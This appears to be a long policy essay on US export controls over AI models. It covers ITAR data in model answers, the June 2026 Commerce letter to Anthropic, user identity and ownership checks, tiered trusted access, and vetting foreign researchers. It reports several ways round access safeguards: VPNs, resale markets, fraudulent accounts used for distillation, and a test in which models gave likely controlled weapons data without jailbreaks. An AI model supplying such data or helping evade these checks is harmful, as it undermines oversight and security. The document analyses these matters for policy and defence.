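The Law Reform Institute tested whether public AI models would produce technical data controlled under the ITAR. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fall under those rules. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as ITAR technical data. The institute has not said which categories. Nobody built anything from the answers, so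 the test does not show that they were correct.

The basic argument seems right to me. An American consultant who explained the same design to a foreign client by telephone would need a licence, and it would be odd if a company could avoid that requirement by having software do the explaining. But several things limit how often the requirement applies. Many entries on the control list cover only technology "required" for a controlled item, which roughly means the part that gives the item its controlled performance, so general engineering help does not count under those entries. Published information is also outside the rules, and models learn largely from published text. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a private answer to one user is not itself a publication. Both points are fair, but if the information is already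 on a public website, a private answer that repeats it is still uncontrolled under the EAR.

Whether the answer works also matters, because a plausible but wrong schematic is hardly "necessary" for building anything. It can take an expert hours to determine whether an answer works, check the control list and look for earlier publication, while the model replies in seconds without reliably identifying the user.

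Their argument makes only some answers exports, judged case by case, and would not cover an ordinary answer such as a pasta recipe. It therefore doesn't support the June letter, which named the two models and not any category of answer. Rozenshtein says that to justify shutting out every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release.

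### The engineer's request

Suppose the Canadian engineer works for an AI company in San Francisco. As part of a safety test, the engineer asks an unreleased model, running on servers in Oregon, for working code that exploits a flaw in hospital software, and the model writes it.

If only the weights are controlled, export law does not cover an engineer merely seeing text on a screen. BIS's opinions on cloud software lead to the same result, unless the text is itself controlled technology.

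The control list covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", and technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. The finished exploit may therefore need no licence, even though a long explanation of how to build others like it may need one. The explanation would probably need no licence for this engineer, because the national-security controls on that technology apply to every country except Canada, but showing it to a Chinese colleague on a work visa might require one. Just Security's article on vetting says that licence exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

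If the answer counted as ITAR technical data, the stricter rules would apply, and the engineer's birth in Shanghai and former Chinese citizenship could lead to a refusal.

Under the June letter's reading, the export takes place when the company gives the engineer access, whatever the model later answers. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept to this reading but lifted the licence requirement, which he still thought he had the power to impose. Axios quotes the letter's statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, "including deemed exports and reexports", for its foreign employees.

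| Reading of the law | Canadian engineer | Chinese colleague on a work visa |
|---|---|---|
| Only weights are controlled | No licence | No licence |
| Some answers are controlled technology | Probably no licence for exploit code or an explanation | Perhaps, if the answer explains how to develop intrusion software |
| Any access is a release, as in the June letter | Licence, if BIS has written to the company about the model | Licence, if BIS has written to the company about the model |
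| Remote Access Security Act, if it becomes law | Only if a new rule covers the model and Canadians | Only if a new rule covers the model and Chinese citizens |

The company would not need a licence for a colleague with a green card in any of these cases. If the engineer downloaded the raw weights, the readings would mostly agree, because obtaining the weights is probably a release. The company would then need a licence if BIS had listed such weights or written to the company about them.

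### Legion's lawsuit and free speech

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, is an American company that had built its product on Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and also planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claims a "contractual right and license" to use the model, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argues that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency-powers act, and that equating access with release does not follow from the statute or the EAR.

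Those arguments are strong on the meaning of "export", but Legion may never get to make them in court. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after the suit began, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear such a case anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did, and the department reserved the right to bring the requirement back. Congress has also exempted decisions under ECRA from the usual judicial review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so Legion would have to show that the department had no power to act at all or had violated the Constitution. No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026.

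The complaint also argues that Fable 5's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from government control. This claim has an obvious weakness because the protection is part of the emergency-powers act, while the letter relied on ECRA.

A direct First Amendment claim would not have that problem. In the 1990s programmers challenged export licences for encryption code, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The court did not rule out all government restrictions on source code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the debates that followed those suits settled that export law can cover intangible code.

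The free-speech question is less settled for AI models. A company can argue that choosing how its model answers is a form of expression, and users in the United States, including the Canadian engineer, can claim a right to receive information. Judges tend to distrust licence schemes that give officials open-ended discretion over speech, and the June letter set no standards for granting a licence. The government would reply that it was restricting a hacking tool for what it does, not for any opinion it expresses. I think a court would probably take that reply seriously for working exploit code, but much less seriously for a model that also drafts legal briefs, which is what Legion used it for.

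### A published control

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly course, in which BIS would work out which technical features make a model dangerous and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list. The category is for items that no existing entry covers but that BIS thinks need control quickly. A listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every country except Canada.

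A listing of that kind would impose the same duties on every developer whose model met the description, including Anthropic's competitors. Companies would also know in advance which models needed a licence and could tell BIS where the description was too broad. The engineer might not need a licence if BIS again left out Canada.

But putting a model on the list makes it a controlled item without making its use an export. A company would have to apply to BIS for a licence before sending the weights abroad, and probably before letting a foreign employee obtain a copy. To control use by people who only ask the model questions, BIS would still have to abandon the position it has held since 2009, or the Senate would have to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

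## Can a company tell which of its users are foreign?

Even if BIS had clear power over remote use of a model, the provider would have to work out which users a rule covered. Our Canadian engineer in San Francisco pays for a chatbot with an American bank card, gives a Californian telephone number and connects through an American internet company. To the provider, the engineer looks like any other American customer, and less foreign than a US citizen who logs in from a hotel in Paris. This difficulty is why Anthropic switched its two models off for everyone in June.

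### What a provider knows about a user

A provider has evidence of where its users live or work, but very little of it bears on their citizenship. Every request comes from a network address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country. A payment card shows where the issuing bank is, a telephone number has a country code, and a work email address or company account identifies an employer.

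An identity document is better evidence of whether a user is foreign. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driver's licences and national identity cards among the accepted documents. The engineer could show a California driver's licence, which the state issues to residents of any citizenship. A Canadian passport would prove Canadian citizenship, but the engineer would not be a foreign person under the EAR if they also had a green card or an American passport. To confirm whether a user is a foreign person, a provider would have to ask for a US passport, a green card or proof of refugee status, but many Americans have no passport.

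The provider could ask people whether they are foreign persons. Most would answer honestly, but the foreign intelligence officers whom the June letter was supposed to stop would not. Because civil liability is strict, a false answer would not fully protect the company.

Providers know even less about people who use company accounts. If an American bank buys access for 5,000 employees, the provider knows who the bank is but not the citizenship of its programmers, some of whom are probably in the country on work visas. Only the bank could check each employee's status, so it would have to tell the provider which logins to disable and update the list whenever it hired somebody or an employee received a green card.

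### Location, nationality or ownership?

A rule can depend on where a user is, what citizenship or immigration status they have, or who owns the company they work for, so the same person can pass one test and fail another.

| Rule | What the provider must find out | Canadian engineer in San Francisco | American visiting Shanghai | Toronto start-up with a Shenzhen parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter of 12 June | Foreign-person status and location | Licence needed | Licence needed, read literally | Licence needed |
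| OpenAI's country limits | Where the user connects and pays | Allowed | May lose access | Allowed |
| Anthropic's terms | Location, and ownership of companies | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| BIS rule of November on remote computing | Headquarters of the customer or its parent | Not affected | Not affected | May trigger a chip licence for a large cluster |

A provider can estimate a user's location from data it already has. Finding out who owns a company takes more work, but companies have to register somewhere and usually leave records. Nationality is the hardest to establish because the provider has to demand documents from everyone, including citizens the rule does not cover. The AI companies' own bans mostly rely on location and ownership.

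### Blocking by country

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* does not list China, and anyone who uses or resells the service in an unlisted place risks losing their account. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unlisted country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. The company warns there that customers may have trouble logging in while they travel, and that some may still have trouble after they return home.

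A virtual private network (VPN) defeats a simple check of a user's IP address by sending traffic through a server in another country, so the provider sees only that server's address. Many people use a VPN for privacy or because their employer requires one, so a provider that blocked every VPN would lose many lawful customers. Resellers are harder to deal with because they buy access in a permitted country and sell it to people elsewhere, whom the provider may never identify.

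Country blocks have often failed. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report from June 2026, describes startups, researchers and enthusiasts across China who reach Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, despite its safeguards. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a resale market that had grown rapidly. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

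The most precise figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, in breach of its regional restrictions. The average was about 670 per account. A programmer can reach that number in a few weeks of ordinary work, so a single account might not have looked suspicious.

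These reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many people tried to get in and gave up. The resale market suggests that the blocks make access more expensive and less reliable, since otherwise fewer people would pay an intermediary. That may deter a student, but it is unlikely to deter a company that wants to copy a model worth billions of dollars.

### Checking documents

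Anthropic began asking some customers for photo identification in April 2026. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's coding tool the same week, though he did not know whether the new policy was the reason. By the weekend he was using OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI also barred customers in China but did not then ask for identification. A strict check at one company can send barred users to a competitor, and only a rule that covered every provider would prevent that.

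Document checks can also shut out people the company means to serve. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users complained in October on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified themselves with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and its help page lists various reasons it may ban accounts, including repeated policy violations. People who passed the check with a Russian passport also had no reason to post about it.

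Some Chinese passport holders said their accounts were closed after verification, while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 12 November, eligibility depends on where users are and who controls their company, so a Chinese student in London should qualify. But a passport doesn't show where its holder is now, and if Anthropic's systems treat a Chinese or Russian passport as a sign that someone is hiding their location, they will wrongly exclude some emigrants.

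### What a 1 per cent error rate means

Suppose a service checks all of its 10 million users, and the check is wrong 1 per cent of the time for both lawful and barred users. The result depends heavily on how many users the rule bars, so the table shows three invented cases.

| Users whom the rule bars | Lawful users blocked | Barred users who pass | Lawful users as a share of everyone blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
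| 10,000 (0.1%) | 99,900 | 100 | 91% |
| 200,000 (2%) | 98,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 6 million (60%) | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0.7% |

The first case resembles a rule against a small group, such as employees of listed military companies. The check stops 9,900 of them but also blocks ten times as many people outside the group. The last case resembles the June letter, which covered every foreign person in the world. Most of the people the check blocks are its intended targets, but 60,000 others it was meant to stop still get through, and a hostile intelligence service needs only one account.

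Assuming a uniform error rate overstates how well the check works, because barred users try to get around it. If half of the 200,000 barred users in the middle case borrow or buy someone else's verified account, about 101,000 barred users have access instead of 2,000, while the number of lawful users blocked stays at 98,000. Barred users can also try repeatedly. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of passing on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Providers can reduce that chance by linking attempts that share a device or a payment card.

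Lawful users can appeal, and many of the 98,000 would eventually get their accounts back. If all 98,000 appealed and each appeal took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 24,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 14 people. A large AI company could afford that, but it would be a serious burden for a small one. Even users who won their appeals would lose access to the model while they waited.

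### The privacy cost

Checking everyone also creates a large store of passport and face images. Anthropic's outside contractor, Persona Identities, holds them. Anthropic says it can view the images when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them or train models on them. It shares them only where the law requires. That exception matters to a political exile, who may not want any record linking their real name to a chatbot account.

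TechRadar reported in April that some users were already worried about the storage of their data. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* cites a warning from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, about concentrating sensitive identity data with a few vendors, and notes that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face a check. Anthropic says it asks for identification only in "a few use cases", which limits the damage from a leak, but a user who is asked has little choice but to comply or leave.

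### Checking who owns a company

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies based elsewhere but controlled from an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called it the first public ban of this kind by a major American AI company and said it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

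Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services wherever it operates, whatever its employees want. This supports an ownership test better than a nationality test. A Chinese parent company can order a subsidiary to hand over its work, and it appoints the managers who would have to refuse. It has no such control over a Chinese engineer who works at a Canadian bank.

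Ownership is still easy to obscure. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a start-up in Toronto. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company an interest of only 36 per cent, but it controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. Anthropic's ban refers to control, so it probably covers the start-up. To find this out, the provider would need reliable shareholder records from two countries. An owner can also add layers of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, or put shares in a friend's name. A lower ownership threshold, such as the 25 per cent line in the 2024 cloud proposal, would catch more of these structures, but also ordinary companies with a large Chinese investor.

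The test has visibly failed even with famous companies. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a Financial Times report that Ant Financial gave employees Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Other Chinese companies got access through cloud providers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let engineers expense personal subscriptions but did not supply access itself, according to five employees. A check on corporate owners cannot detect these subscriptions, because the customer on record is an individual. Anthropic responded to the findings by tightening its restrictions, according to The Free Press Journal.

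### What allies lost

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost the two models in June. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a foreign government can now revoke that access in days.

Few allies can build a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. The obvious alternative is a model that anyone can download, and most of the best are Chinese. In July, British and American government testers ran one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American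 models with their safeguards off. Zhipu's September model has since narrowed the gap, reaching about the level of Mythos Preview.

Chinese developers quickly used the June episode in their marketing. Knowledge Atlas, better known as Zhipu or Z.ai, posted that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal". Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the episode, according to Fortune (2026). The company had also just released a new model, so the order does not explain all of the rise.

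Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A German hospital gains more from installing its updates than from access to Mythos 5. But trust is hard to rebuild, and a ministry choosing software for the next ten years will take the June letter into account.

They propose that allies negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would be worth little unless it came from the US government, since no contract with Anthropic could have overridden the letter. The government might reasonably refuse to give up its power to act in an emergency, but it could still promise advance notice and a period in which hospitals and power companies keep working while officials investigate.

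### Trusted customers and tiered access

A company can also leave its ordinary product open and check only the people who want its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this for hacking in the spring of 2026, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the standard model refused or offered safer help. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but would not test it on a live website. A third version, for specialists who had passed stronger checks, ran the test.

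The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar scheme. An individual researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is only for organisations, each limited to 75 users. Applicants must attest to background checks and secure devices, and show proof of experience, such as professional certifications or a past test report. The top tier, for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

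The listed requirements do not mention nationality. A Canadian and an American with the same job would submit the same evidence, which is much more directly relevant to the risk than a passport. To address the resale problem, Anthropic also bars approved organisations from serving customers through the programme without separate permission, and from 15 December the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived access keys, which are easy to pass on.

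OpenAI used location as a rough first filter for biology. In April, it released GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, only to qualified business customers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, which must do legitimate research with a public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict access to approved users. The separate plan for academic labs in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* still covers only US universities, so a professor in Toronto needs a business agreement but one in Boston does not. For biology work on its ordinary models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for details about themselves and their intended use.

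Trusted lists favour people who already have credentials. To enter Anthropic's middle tier, a small security firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work, so even a highly skilled new firm has to wait. Anthropic's reviews were also taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic relies on customers' own statements for some safeguards, including background checks, and even a trusted bank can employ a thief. Neither developer appears to have published figures on how many approved users later misused their access.

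Even so, the numbers are far more manageable. If 50,000 people apply for advanced cyber access and the check is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it wrongly refuses at most 500 of them. They can still use the ordinary model while they appeal.

Cyber defenders in allied countries can be included in such a scheme without a nationality rule. IDM, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including Japan, Germany, Australia and India. Anthropic declined to confirm the countries. This access is politically vulnerable. The June letter cut off approved foreign partners along with everyone else, and foreign applicants for the top tier of the newer programme still depend on a review that involves the US government.

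### Checking only the largest buyers of computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks like those banks use for customers who rent machines to train their own models. The scheme would apply only to customers above a threshold of total computing operations. Providers would verify these customers' identities, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Providers can calculate a customer's operations from the chip hours they already count for billing, without looking at the customer's code or data.

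This scheme is narrower than the identity rules in the 2024 cloud proposal, which would have covered foreign customers of every size. It would not affect a student who rents one chip for a weekend. Egan and Heim also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American providers and encourage China to build its own capacity. A provider can cut off rented computing power at any time, but no one can recall a chip once it is in China.

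The government would have to revise the threshold as training became more efficient, and providers would have to cooperate to catch customers who split a project among several providers. The scheme covers only training, so it would not affect someone who asks questions of a finished model. But a front company that wants to spend $100 million on chips needs bank accounts, contracts and people to sign them, which gives an investigator much more to examine than a chatbot user's $20 subscription and photograph of a passport.

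## How can a company employ foreign researchers under such rules?

An employer knows much more about its staff than a chatbot provider knows about its users. Before our Canadian engineer could start work in San Francisco, the company had to check documents proving a right to work in the United States, and it probably sponsored the visa too. It can therefore identify most of the foreign persons on its payroll. It has more trouble working out which jobs expose them to controlled technology and restricting those jobs without breaking discrimination and privacy laws.

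A company can hire foreign researchers under US export rules, but may need a licence to share certain technology with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Deemed Export FAQs* state that the EAR "does not regulate employment matters". In one of BIS's examples, an American company may hire an Indian citizen who spent three years at an organisation on the Entity List, the public list of restricted foreign parties. The company needs a licence only to share technology that would need one for India. But if the person is on leave from the listed organisation, BIS treats anything the company shares as a transfer to that organisation, and requires a licence even for technology that could go to India without one. An AI lab that hosts a visiting researcher from a listed Chinese university would face the same requirement.

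### The technology control plan

Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have long handled the deemed-export rule with a technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan. The last column of the table combines proposals from two Just Security articles with examples of what an AI lab might do.

| Element | In a factory or laboratory | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior manager answers for compliance | The manager can also delay a model test until access limits are ready |
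| Physical security | Locked workshops, badges, escorts for visitors | Locked server rooms, and separate rooms for sensitive tests |
| Information security | Logs of who opened which file | Logs of what staff ask internal models and what the models answer |
| Personnel screening | Immigration status and restricted-party lists | Stricter checks for people with access to unreleased models or weights |
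| Training | How to handle drawings and samples | How to recognise a controlled answer and whom to tell |
| Self-evaluation | Audits of files and licences | Audits that also sample the model logs |

The biggest change is in information security. A chip factory stores controlled technology in files, so a record of who opened a file shows who received the technology. But an AI model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any file when someone asks it a question. Just Security therefore recommends logging the questions and answers. The logs deter misuse, help the company find violations, and give it evidence if it decides to report its own violation to the government.

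Logging causes difficulties too. A log that contains a controlled answer is itself controlled, so a foreign auditor may need a licence to read it. The logs are also too long for anyone to read in full. If 200 testers each send 100 questions a day, the lab collects 20,000 exchanges daily, and the testers' software agents could add many more. The lab would need an automatic filter to select the few exchanges an expert should review, and the filter would miss some.

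Most employees never need controlled information, so a good plan blocks their access to it without restricting the rest of their work. For example, an engineer of any nationality who speeds up a training program has no reason to see the results of a nerve-agent test.

### Grading the checks

The US government grades its own posts by the damage the holder could do, and investigates people more thoroughly for the higher grades. Just Security's three levels of checks for AI labs follow the same principle. If a lab investigated everyone as thoroughly as the people who guard its weights, it would spend most of the effort on staff who can't reach anything very valuable.

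Labs can borrow questions from section 126.18 of the ITAR for the middle level, the review of foreign contacts for people who test unreleased models. American labs can't use the exemption itself, which the State Department wrote for foreign companies that already have permission to receive American military items and that employ people from third countries. Under the exemption, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

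A company should not copy such rules too literally. Nearly every Chinese researcher has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, if only through phone calls home, so a reviewer who counted those calls would in effect be applying a nationality test. A trained interviewer is needed to distinguish contact with a mother in Shanghai from contact with a recruiter for a state talent programme. If officials have begun to visit the mother, the company has a reason to protect the researcher, but not necessarily a reason to take away the work.

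Just Security suggests vetting the few employees who could move model weights or disable safeguards under an adapted version of SEAD-4, the guidelines federal officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. These cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial trouble, among other things. A lab would add a detailed questionnaire and keep repeating the checks after hiring, since people's circumstances change. Officials wrote SEAD-4 for clearance holders, who are almost always US citizens, so parts of it fit foreigners badly. For example, an investigator may have reason to question an American who acts as if they prefer Canada, but not a Canadian who does the same. Debts and pressure on relatives are relevant for citizens and foreigners alike.

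Some security specialists want the government to help design these checks. According to Just Security, the SL5 Task Force has proposed graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls in its standard for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo accepts that this screening has to be balanced against quick hiring and might need exceptions to employment law.

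Nevo also recommends technical limits that would reduce the number of people a lab has to investigate. Even trusted staff would reach the weights only through hardened interfaces that restrict how much data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the interface releases one gigabyte a day, copying them would take more than five years. An employee who works through such an interface poses much less risk than one with a copy on a laptop, so the lab can reserve its most intrusive checks for the people who maintain the interface.

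### Applying for a licence

Suppose our engineer has a Chinese colleague on a work visa who is due to test whether an unreleased model can help someone design chemical-production equipment. If the lab expects some of the model's answers to contain technology that needs a licence for China, it must apply to BIS for one before the colleague starts the test.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) list the documents a company sends with a license application for a foreign researcher: copies of the researcher's passport, visa and work permit; the company's technology control plan; a letter of explanation; and the researcher's résumé. BIS returns any application that lists more than one person.

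In the letter, the lab gives the address where the work will take place, identifies the technology by its number on the control list, and explains what the colleague will do with it, for which "for research purposes" is too vague. The lab also says what it hopes to gain from the colleague's work and whether comparable technology is available abroad. The résumé lists the colleague's place of birth, every foreign citizenship and permanent residency, education, jobs, publications and military service, and must explain any gaps.

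An AI lab will find it awkward to describe the technology in its application, because BIS wants a statement that defines and limits what the foreign researcher will receive. A machine-tool company can provide that because it knows what is in its drawings, but a lab tests a model partly because it doesn't know what the model will answer. The lab could apply to share a whole category of technology, which makes approval harder to get, or describe only the answers it expects and stop the test when something else appears.

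BIS has nine days for a first review and can then send the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State as needed, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Those departments have 30 days to respond. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but that period pauses in a few situations, such as when officials are waiting for the applicant to answer a question. Few cases reach the senior committee, which reviewed 45 in the 2023 fiscal year, while the first committee reviewed 614.

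While the lab waits, the colleague can write ordinary code, use public models and do any other uncontrolled work. The lab must keep the colleague away from the test, including answers shown on a shared screen and the logs. Someone hired specifically to run the test may have little to do.

BIS's policy is to approve a licence application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. Under the standard conditions, the employee signs a promise to get any authorisation the EAR require before passing the technology on. The company reports to BIS every year on whether the employee's job or immigration status has changed. The licence lasts only as long as the employee's visa and work permit remain valid. If the employee gets a green card, the company no longer needs the licence.

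### How long it takes and how often it works

Most published figures cover all export licences, from machine parts to software, and show little about employees in particular. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 37,943 applications, of which officials approved 85 per cent, returned 13 per cent without a decision and denied 2 per cent. Applications took 38 days on average. For calendar year 2025, the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports about 30,500 applications and an average of 62 days.

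People disagree about what caused the slowdown. A July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) blames BIS's current leadership, compares the 62 days with 38 in 2023, and points out that the Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff. BIS compares the 62 days with 60 in 2024 and adds that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. Both comparisons are accurate, so nearly all of the increase came in 2024, before the current administration took office.

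But the average covers only decided applications, so it can stay low even if difficult cases sit undecided for a year. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a trade group. About two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. Asked about other problems, 35 per cent mentioned delays in deemed-export licences. Companies described unjustified rejections, difficulty recruiting foreign nationals and trouble staffing research projects. The sample is small, the companies have a commercial interest in faster approvals, and those with complaints had more reason to respond. Still, the survey is some of the only recent evidence about licences for employees.

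Approval rates also make permission look easier to get than it is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. If a lab assigns a sensitive test to an American because a Chinese colleague's application looks hopeless, the statistics don't include that case.

### Why Chinese nationals are the hard case

The licence exceptions for partner countries don't cover Chinese nationals, who are the largest group of leading AI researchers trained abroad, according to Just Security. A lab therefore usually has to apply for a licence under the EAR if a Chinese researcher's work involves technology controlled for China. If the work falls under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse the licence.

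BIS reports that it approved 281 deemed-export licences for Chinese citizens in 2021, more than for any other nationality, compared with 182 for Iranians and 99 for Indians. Shepardson reported for Reuters that officials approved 69.9 per cent of applications for all China-related exports, including goods, in the 2022 fiscal year and took about 77 days on average. The average for all countries was about 40 days. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that licensing officers' work on China applications was adequate to reduce the risk of wrongly approving an export.

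When BIS restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it let American companies share related technology and source code with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The January 2025 control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, also did not apply to deemed exports to the "permanent regular employees" of certain companies, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Both rules exempted at least some foreign staff, whereas the June 2026 letter to Anthropic expressly covered them.

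Applying for a licence is little help where the ITAR imposes a policy of denial. In such cases, according to Just Security, labs may need to exclude certain employees from work designed to draw out weapons information, such as some chemical and biological tests, but not from the model in general. This is much narrower than a ban, but it still excludes people by nationality. A Chinese chemist who specialises in spotting dangerous syntheses could be barred from the safety work that most needs a chemist.

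### The ban on citizenship discrimination

A company that applies export law too cautiously can break anti-discrimination law. Under section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, an employer with more than three employees may not fire or refuse to hire a protected person because of their citizenship status. The law protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green-card holders, though a green-card holder can lose this protection by waiting too long to apply for citizenship. Employers may discriminate by citizenship status only where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

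The EAR's deemed-export rule exempts nearly the same people that section 1324b protects, and BIS cites that section to define some of them. A company that turns away a refugee "because of export controls" has therefore misread the rule.

Several companies have paid penalties for this mistake. In 2023 General Motors agreed to a $365,000 civil penalty after the Justice Department found that the company had made green-card holders show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. GM had combined its export-control check with the separate check on permission to work. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that excluded protected workers, and the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 for limiting a document-review project to US citizens. The Justice Department also sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had wrongly rejected refugees and people with asylum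 on export-control grounds, but dropped the case in 2025.

Our engineer has less protection, because section 1324b does not protect workers on temporary visas from discrimination based on citizenship status. A lab may decline to sponsor any visas, but it may not reject the engineer for being of Chinese origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that have legally imposed security requirements. That act also covers how a company assigns work, while section 1324b's rule on citizenship status covers only recruitment, hiring and firing.

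These laws affect when and how a lab asks about citizenship. The safest course is to make the job offer first, and then ask everyone hired for a controlled role whether they belong to one of the exempt groups. Those who belong to one don't need to say which country they come from. Only the others have to supply the birthplace and citizenship details for a licence application, and the lab should keep those papers apart from its work-permit records. When reviewing foreign contacts, the lab should ask all testers the same questions, wherever they were born. This also improves security, because some of the spy cases involve citizens.

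### California's law on background reports

Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must tell the person what the investigation covers, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argues that the act in effect prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence. Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, an organisation that fights economic espionage, says a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A report could show a spy which contacts investigators had noticed, and so which to hide next time. Lyons wants Congress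 to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run the checks. He also complains that employers cannot know whether a new recruit is also paid by a Chinese military programme, because nobody has to disclose it.

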